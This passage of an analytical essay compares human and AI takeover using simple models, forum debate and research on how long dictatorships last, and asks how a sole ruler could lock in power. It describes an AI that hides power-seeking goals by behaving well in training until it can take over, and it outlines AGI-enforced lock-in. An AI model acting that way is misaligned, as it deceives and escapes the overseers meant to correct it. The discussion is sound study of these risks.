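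A simple model shows how much this correction matters. Give each agent a score for how good its goals are and another for its respect for rules, and suppose that only the tenth with the least respect for rules would seize power. If both scores follow a bell curve, the average goal score among those who would take over is:

average − 1.755 × spread × correlation

The spread is the standard deviation of the goal scores, and the correlation measures how closely the two scores go together. The human average is set at 0.

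| | Average goals | Spread | Correlation | Average goals among those who would take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| AI, if bad goals and rule-breaking usually go together | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| AI, if they are only loosely linked | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

In both AI rows, the typical AI has better goals than the typical human. Yet the AI that takes over is much worse than the human usurper in one row and better in the other. The two are equal when the AI correlation is about 0.46. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the human correlation of 0.8 is based on the assumption that people willing to seize the world usually have bad goals too.

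Davidson expects the sort of person who would seize power to be self-obsessed. He adds that many such people behave badly because it gets them something, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to. But humans are capable of revenge and sadism, which he thinks are less likely in AI. He also puts a lot of weight on competence. A human ruler might make disastrous mistakes in dealing with threats or dangerous inventions, whereas an AI able to take over would probably be too clever to make them. The AI would not have this advantage over a human ruler who took good advice from AI.

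### Objections to preferring the AI

The objection that does most damage to Davidson's lean concerns how hard it is to give AI good values at all. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several readers say that he may be right if this is easy but wrong if it is hard. A takeover would be evidence that it is hard. Suppose that we start out 80 per cent confident that it is easy, and that AI would take over 5 per cent of the time in an easy world and 50 per cent of the time in a hard one. After a takeover, the chance that we live in the easy world is:

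(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29 per cent

If the AI's future would be worth 10 units in the easy world and nothing in the hard one, its expected value is 2.9. A human ruler whose future was worth 5 would then be better in expectation, even though we had been fairly confident that AI would turn out well.

One reader explains that good behaviour in training might not show which of the two worlds we are in, because an AI that understood its situation and wanted power later would behave perfectly until it could take over, whatever its goals. Training would reward that behaviour, so it could not filter out the bad goals behind it. Davidson hopes that developers can use AI they already trust to monitor slightly more capable AI, and so on up to superhuman systems. If that works, they may catch the deception early.

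Davidson also doubts that AI would want anything incomprehensible to us, because both humans and AI learn the concepts that describe the world well. Another reader answers that networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. One network meant to recognise tumours in medical images learned to recognise measuring rulers instead. This doesn't refute Davidson's claim about concepts, since "measuring ruler" is a human concept, but pursuing a goal that is easy to describe can still leave nothing of value in the universe.

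The same reader argues that AI would be much more likely than a human to cause extinction, since hardly anyone wants humanity gone and most people want things from other people, such as love or obedience. Someone else replies that no human has ever been able to do without others. Hitler needed collaborators, but with obedient AI he could have replaced nearly everyone with companions he liked better. The first reader answers that even a small surviving population, unlike extinction, would leave some chance of a better world later.

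Distance might limit the harm a human ruler did. One participant suggests that a cruel man mostly cares about what happens near him, so people in remote galaxies might live quite well. But he would have to let them settle there, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might prefer to send machines to store those galaxies' energy for his own use.

Davidson's arguments lead one participant to think that human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty. That reading is reasonable, because the case for AI depends on the AI keeping decent values even though its developers failed to make it accept control, while the case for a human requires only ordinary human tastes and some luck about who takes over.

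### Who the first upload would be

An upload would also be a human ruler, but would be selected differently. Current methods destroy the brain, so the first candidates would probably be people who were dying, people who had already died and had their brains preserved, or people who cared so much about uploading that they would accept death for an uncertain chance of waking up in a computer. None of these groups is obviously crueller than average, but the third might contain more very ambitious people and more who are unusually devoted to their own survival.

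A laboratory or government that ran the project would also have a say in who took power. It could interview candidates, study their past and turn most of them away, and after the scan it could test saved copies in staged situations. Nobody can do this with a dictator who rises through an army. If screening caught nine out of ten malevolent candidates in the earlier example and passed everyone else, the chance of a malevolent ruler would fall from 17 per cent to about 2. But the operators might screen for other traits, such as hard work if they were a company or loyalty if they were an army. A clever candidate would also know what the interviewers hoped to hear.

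The second stage of selection could undo the first, so operators who chose a kind volunteer might still end up with a ruler who lacks that kindness. The upload most likely to take over is the one that changes itself fastest, and a careful person who feared damaging her own mind would fall behind a reckless one. The changes could also alter the traits that made people trust the volunteer. If an experimenter tried thousands of alterations and kept the most productive copies, some of them might work harder because they cared less about other people.

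### The claim that secure power improves people

Selection determines only what the ruler is like at first. Herd thinks what happens afterwards matters more, because people change a great deal over time, mostly in response to their circumstances. His central claim is that secure, unlimited power would improve most people, although pursuing power has usually made them worse.

He believes that historical rulers behaved badly largely because they were in danger. A king who lost his throne could expect to die, perhaps after watching his family die, so he had reason to strike first at anyone who might threaten him. Rulers also competed with each other for money and land. A ruler with no rivals and an army of loyal machines would have nothing to fear, and he could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself.

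According to Herd, flattery did much of the remaining harm by keeping rulers ignorant. His example is a Soviet regional chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The chief met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years, and he later killed himself. Herd thinks bad information and incompetence killed far more people under dictatorships than cruelty did. A ruler could ask an honest superintelligent AI for the truth, and he would hear criticism from people who no longer threatened him. Herd thinks people grow by facing criticism when they feel safe.

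His opponent in their 2026 debate responds by citing Leopold II, who was a good king to the Belgians while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. Leopold ruled both at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. The opponent concludes that people suffer most when the gap in power between them and their ruler is widest, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would open the widest gap in history.

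Belgium and the Congo differed in more than one way. Belgium had a parliament and a constitution, which supports the opponent, but the Congo had rubber, and Herd says that greed for it explains the cruelty. A ruler with machines would not need forced labour. The opponent replies that not needing people can be just as dangerous. The United States had little need for Native Americans and took their land. Herd answers that land was scarce, while this ruler would have more than he could ever use. The opponent then asks why we should expect to be the ruler's favourite creatures, when he could design new ones that pleased him more.

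That last point holds even if Herd is right about fear and scarcity. Removing a ruler's reasons to harm people doesn't give him reasons to care about them, and people often care a great deal about some groups and not at all about others. A safer and happier Leopold might have been even kinder to the Belgians and still not have cared about the Congolese. Herd counts someone as good if they have more goodwill than ill will overall, which doesn't take into account who receives the goodwill.

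Flattery might not disappear either. The opponent notes that rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them, and expects them to want the same from AI. Herd replies that the ruler would have to explicitly order the AI to flatter him, and that such an order is harder to forget than ordinary self-deception. He might still give the order, because many people would rather not know what their critics think of them. With absolute power, he could give it once and be comfortable from then on.

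### Why experiments can't settle it

Experiments on power can't reproduce the situation that Herd describes. The best known is the mock prison that the psychologist Philip Zimbardo ran at Stanford University in 1971. He randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners and planned to continue for two weeks, but stopped after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. Recordings later showed that a member of his staff had urged a reluctant guard to be tougher, so the cruelty can't be attributed to power alone. Three decades later, two British psychologists set up a similar prison for the BBC with 15 men. The guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

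Both experiments were small, and neither gave anyone secure power. Supervisors and cameras watched the guards, who knew they would soon go home, and the prisoners could resist. Economists run a simpler test called the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. The "dictator" controls a few dollars for a few minutes, then goes back to depending on other people. Laboratory studies can test how people behave with a little power that will soon end, which may be close to the opposite of what Herd has in mind.

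People who already feel safe are another imperfect comparison. One reader of the debate pointed out that many people in rich countries face little physical danger but still worry constantly about what others think of them. A ruler might likewise want to control culture so that everyone admired him. Herd accepts that rivalry for status could survive, but he thinks it is far less stressful than the fear of torture and that a ruler could easily win people's approval by making their lives better.

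### A ruler who never asks to be better

Even if an honest adviser could make a ruler wiser, the ruler would have to ask for that help, and another reader thinks many people never would. Moral growth often starts with hardship or dissatisfaction, and a ruler could avoid both. The reader doubts that a three-year-old given absolute power would ever grow into a good man if he never had to face a challenge he hadn't requested. An adult who could have anything might stop growing for much the same reason.

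Herd's optimism seems to rely on a ruler having a long time to change. If the ruler has even a small chance each day of asking his AI to help him become a better person, he will almost certainly ask eventually. At a constant 0.1 per cent a day, the probability that he has asked is about 31 per cent after one year and 97 per cent after ten.

The result changes completely if the chance falls as he gets used to his life. Suppose that it starts at 0.1 per cent a day and declines smoothly, halving every year. The probability that he ever asks, over all future time, is:

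1 − e^(−0.001 × 365 / ln 2) ≈ 41 per cent

He will probably never ask, even if he lives forever. His chance of asking in the first year is about 23 per cent, which is more than half of his chance of ever asking. How quickly he settles into his habits matters much more than how long he reigns. If his chance of asking halved every month instead, the total would be only about 4 per cent, and if it halved every ten years, the total would be above 99 per cent.

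The same reader points out that, before asking for moral help, a ruler might have his AI alter his mind in some strange way that removed any interest in becoming better. If every day he had a 0.1 per cent chance of asking for moral help and a 0.3 per cent chance of making a change like that, he would ask for help first only a quarter of the time, however long he lived.

Herd replied that a ruler need not change his values at all. If he cares about people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he can tell his AI to make their lives better, and it will. This claim is more modest and easier to believe, but it gives up much of what made the original claim interesting, because the outcome would then depend on the goodwill the ruler started with, and therefore on who takes power. If his goodwill were slight, he would also have to weigh it against whatever else he wanted to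 do with the resources.

A ruler who did ask for help would still need to choose an adviser. One AI might encourage him to look for contradictions in his beliefs and care about everyone equally. Another might tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian, or might invent an ideology that suited him perfectly. The values he ended up with could depend more on the people who trained the AI than on anything he discovered himself.

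### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Who took power wouldn't matter much if careful thought led everyone to the same values. Any ruler would eventually reach those values and pursue them, as long as he reflected and acted on his conclusions. The readers who told MacAskill that a single ruler might well produce a near-best future were assuming this. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption in their essay for Forethought. A sole ruler does make part of the problem easier, since only one person has to find the right values and want to act on them.

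MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so today's agreement that they are good may not last once everybody has plenty of them. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both build hospitals. With unlimited technology, the first might prefer a universe of uniform bliss in which nobody wanted anything, which the second would find nearly worthless.

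We have also done very little moral thinking so far, and people whose views are close now may move far apart as they think further. Two people who leave the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than 2 metres apart after walking 10 metres, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Social pressure keeps people's moral views close as well. In 1890 the Mormon Church gave up polygamy under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A sole ruler would face no such pressure.

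What happens next depends partly on whether there are moral truths. *Moral realists* think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, much as claims about physics are. If they are right, a superintelligent adviser might discover the truth and explain it to the ruler. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that truth to seem very strange to most people, so the ruler might not want to act on it.

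Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it. If so, the ruler might learn the moral truth and carry on as before, as many people do after deciding that they ought to give more to charity. If not, learning it would change what he wanted, so he would have a selfish reason not to find out. He could tell his adviser never to raise the subject. Politicians already choose advisers who share their general outlook and will help them act on it, and they rarely ask to be told that their basic values are wrong.

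*Anti-realists* think there are no moral truths of this kind. On one common version, what is good for the ruler to do depends on what he would want after ideal reflection. He would then find it easier to act on his conclusions, since they would come from his own concerns, but there would be little reason to expect anyone else to share them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even two people who decided to create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of mind should have them. There might be a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had, and no fact about how to rank them.

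They would also have to agree on how to reflect. When an intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person might give up the intuition and another might give up the theory. Someone else might refuse to consider any conclusion too far from his starting views. If there is no correct method, two equally honest and intelligent rulers could start with similar values, make no factual mistakes and still want very different futures.

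Herd expects most people to arrive at roughly the same position, which would give others freedom and happiness while the ruler kept a large share of resources for his own projects. The reader who doubted that a ruler would ask for help compares this to a Christian's inability to imagine anyone living for thousands of years without turning to God. The comparison is fair, because people tend to expect reflection to lead to views they already hold, and no one has lived long enough to test Herd's prediction.

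The same argument bears on Davidson's choice between a human ruler and an AI. Forethought finds it less plausible than many people do that humans would come to agree after long reflection while AI would end up with a different view, because shared human tastes are far too vague to lead different people to the same precise view of the best future. People would need something outside human nature to bring them to agreement, such as overwhelmingly strong arguments or a quality in good experiences that anyone who had them would recognise, and that might lead AI to the same view. If nothing like that exists, a human ruler would probably also miss the best future by almost anyone else's standards. He would have a clearer advantage over an AI with accidental goals by a much lower standard, because he would be more likely to want other people around.

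## Whether the outcome would be permanent

A selfish ruler who never came to want anything better would still cause a shriek only if his hold on the world lasted, and Bostrom counts even several million years as brief. *What is lock-in* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI (an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) forms a singleton and its values never change. For the outcome to be permanent, then, both the ruler's power and his wishes would have to last.

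### What has ended tyrannies so far

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, catalogued the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its rules about who can lead and whose interests count, so one regime can outlive several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median among military regimes and those built around one man was eight. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 per cent chance of collapse in any year, compared with about 13 per cent for military regimes.

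A dictator's death seldom ends the regime. Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that the regimes of today's elderly dictators will probably survive them. She and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a leader died in office, and in 32 per cent of cases when leaders left in other ways.

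One-man regimes are more vulnerable. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, say that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated power in his own hands. When Guinea's Sékou Touré died in 1984, for example, the army seized power before his party could arrange the succession. But a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that about 80 per cent of such regimes survive the leader's death.

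An upload could avoid death by keeping backups of itself, so it would need no heir. A biological ruler with loyal AI would still die unless medicine stopped him ageing, but his AI could install his chosen successor or keep carrying out his wishes.

Milan Svolik (2012) divides the threats dictators face into those from the people they rule and those from the elites they rule with. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, report that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the Cold War, while popular protest has become more important. Both threats would fade if machines or loyal copies replaced soldiers, officials and workers. The main danger would then come from the few people able to change the machines' instructions, any of whom could depose the ruler without raising an army.

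Foreign armies have ended some of the worst tyrannies, including Hitler's in 1945 and Pol Pot's in 1979. A sole ruler of the whole world would face no foreign armies on Earth, though he might one day encounter an alien civilization.

### How small the risk would have to be

Suppose that all this reduced the chance of overthrow to 1 per cent per century. That would make the ruler about 200 times safer than the monarchies in the study. His chances of lasting would be:

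10,000 years: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

100,000 years: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 per cent

His average reign would be about 10,000 years, which is far too short to count as a shriek unless his successors were just as bad. Making him another thousand times safer would only delay the end of his reign, so he could rule permanently only if the risk kept falling.

| Chance of overthrow | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years | Lasts a billion years |
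|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.001% every century | 99.9% | 99% | Practically zero |
| 1% in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 95% | 93% | 85% |
| 1% in the first century, then halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

How fast the risk falls also matters. In the third row, the risk approaches zero so slowly that the ruler is certain to lose power eventually, although he will probably last a billion years first. In the bottom row, the risks of all future centuries add up to only 2 per cent, so he will probably never lose power.

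### How a ruler could keep lowering the risk

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill responds to the common objection that no regime could last this long because nothing in history has. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children don't share their parents' values, inventions upset the existing order and outsiders interfere. Technology might end all four of these causes of change.

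His account of how this could happen draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In his summary, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could take four steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Let that AGI run the country, or make every military and police machine obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The machines would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
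3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution. The same method could preserve one person's selfish wishes if he could state them clearly enough or had a copy of himself to consult. In another example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

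Exact storage is the easiest part. A computer can prevent errors from building up, as they do when scribes copy from earlier copies, by comparing several copies and restoring whatever appears in most of them. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an error in a particular digit, and a computer compares three copies every year, the chance that most of them have that digit wrong is about 3 in a million. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 8 trillion. A mind contains a great many digits and might need more copies, but each additional pair reduces the risk roughly 300-fold.

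Permanence requires this kind of steep fall, but it happens only for errors that strike each copy independently. An enemy who learned to rewrite one copy might be able to rewrite them all.

Rebellion might disappear as well. A ruler who could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approved of him. Forethought points out that he would then have no need to spy on them. New inventions would stop threatening him once civilisation had discovered nearly everything, and better forecasting would help him avoid mistakes.

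He would also have to prevent new rivals from emerging elsewhere. According to *How to make the future better*, one country or company might turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by claiming the solar system's unowned resources. These could give it a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would be too great an advantage for anyone who remained on Earth to catch up.

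A ruler would not need all of this on the first day. Forethought calls the process by which short-term control turns into permanent control *lock-in escape velocity*. A government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. If each of these terms carried a 5 per cent risk of failure, the government would need to survive 27 of them to pass a billion years, and its chance of doing so would be:

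0.95²⁷ ≈ 25 per cent

If the risk of falling halved each term, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. The first few terms would be the most dangerous for the ruler and the best opportunity for anyone who wants to stop him.

MacAskill doesn't claim that lock-in is certain. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. That is one person's judgement, and others who share his general view have been uneasy about the argument. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this claim among the weakest points in his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* argues the case much more fully,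 but nobody can test a forecast about the next billion years.

### Drift among copies and successors

Error correction can keep a stored mind exactly as it was, but a ruler's mind has to run in order to govern. A running mind learns from what happens to it, and over thousands of years it might come to want different things. The ruler could restart himself from a saved version every year, but he would lose whatever he had learned, apart from the notes he left himself. Restarting more often would make his values more stable but might make him worse at dealing with new dangers.

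Self-improvement makes drift harder to prevent. The original upload could question a slightly improved successor and judge whether it still had the same aims, but it might not understand a vastly more intelligent one well enough to do this. Each version could check the next instead, but if every upgrade had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the ruler's values in a way the checkers missed, the chance of at least one such change in 2,000 upgrades would be about 86 per cent. This source of drift would end once no further improvements were possible.

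A ruler might also protect his values by editing them. Forethought describes a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. A preference can also be self-preserving if it includes a wish to keep it. An egoist might make himself unable to want to give up power in the same way. Fixing his beliefs about facts would be riskier, because he could never correct a mistaken belief that he was safe.

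Value drift would probably not restore much of what the world had lost. A successor with slightly different wishes would still control everything, and random changes have no tendency to make anyone care about other people. They might only replace an egoist's love of monuments with a love of music. If copies of the mind came to want different things and none could defeat the others, power would be divided among them, but perhaps with little moral variety, since they would all have begun as the same selfish person.

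### Distance and unknown dangers

Distance would weaken the control of a ruler who spread beyond the solar system. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so he could wait up to 200,000 years for a reply from the far side. He couldn't govern distant settlements by giving orders, and would have to send copies of himself or machines that already had his goals. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If he put a settlement around each one, and each had even a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning its instructions, about a hundred would become free of his control.

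The ruler might be unable to retake star systems from rebels. Forethought suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. That advantage would help rebels resist the ruler as much as it would help him resist outsiders.

The value of those hundred free systems depends on which theory of value is right. They could provide much of the future's potential value if value is bounded, but only a billionth of the galaxy's if value is linear in resources. Either way, the rebels would need decent values, and machines that had miscopied a selfish man's goals probably wouldn't have them. Human settlers would be more likely to, which gives the ruler a reason not to send any.

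Other threats might be beyond any ruler's control. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects to Bostrom's claim that a singleton can prevent every threat to its own existence, because some dangers would destroy any agency whatever it did. The universe might run out of usable energy, tear itself apart as it expands, or change into a different physical state that destroys everything within it. The objection is correct about Bostrom's definition, but nobody else would survive such an event to use what the ruler had wasted. A takeover that lasted until then would still count as permanent, because it would have lasted as long as civilisation could have.

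If a disaster killed the ruler and everyone else but left the universe usable, another civilisation could still replace ours. In work published by Forethought, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If no civilisation arose here again, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. These successors might do no better than the ruler, but they would never get the chance to try if he survived and could defend his territory.

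### A ruler who keeps his options open

A ruler could make his power permanent without making his values permanent. He would have selfish reasons to keep his values flexible, since he might be wrong about what would make him happy, and locking in a mistake would make it last for a very long time. Forethought accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values, which would leave many futures still possible. But MacAskill thinks such reflection would be less likely under a dictator.

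This flexibility doesn't prevent lock-in as the 2022 report defines it. A feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. So if a ruler is free to change his mind but almost certainly never will, his values are locked in, even if he hasn't edited himself.

Fear gives dictators a strong reason to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues found that, in the regimes they studied, 69 per cent of leaders who ruled as individual strongmen suffered exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of those who led through a dominant party. An upload would have even more to fear, because its captors could copy it and punish the copies for as long as they liked.

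A dictator who fears punishment after stepping down can seldom trust a promise of immunity, since the next government may break it. Lock-in technology could make such a promise more reliable. Forethought describes how two countries could use AGI to enforce a treaty that neither could later escape, and the same method could guarantee a retired ruler's safety. He could also keep a few galaxies for himself and give up the rest. The guarantee would make it safer to step down, but he would still have to want to do so.

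### What would follow a fall

Removing a tyrant often produces another one. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to a new autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

Democracy followed less than a fifth of the time when coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders forced a regime out, but nearly three-quarters of the time when the regime lost an election or its own leaders changed the rules. The study didn't control for other differences between these countries, so force may not be the cause. But there is another reason to expect little from a coup against a sole ruler. A general who seizes power in an ordinary coup still has to win over soldiers and officials, whereas someone who gained control of the ruler's machines would acquire an obedient army, a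 contented population and every defence against being overthrown.

A voluntary handover therefore looks much more likely to recover the lost value than drift or a palace coup, which would mostly change who held power or how they used it. A successful revolt by ordinary people would fall somewhere in between, because its leaders might be generous but would still have to decide what to do with the existing system of control.

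Even if every early ruler fell, a later one might not. If each new world order had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent good order, and a 97 per cent chance of eventually falling, the world would end up under permanent tyranny two times out of three, however many temporary regimes came first. Good orders might also be more reluctant to entrench themselves, since their members may want later generations to be free to disagree. Forethought gives the opposing argument that leaving the future open also leaves it open to fascists. A good order might avoid both dangers by permanently banning anyone from seizing sole power while leaving everything else open to change, but it would have to trust whatever enforced the ban.
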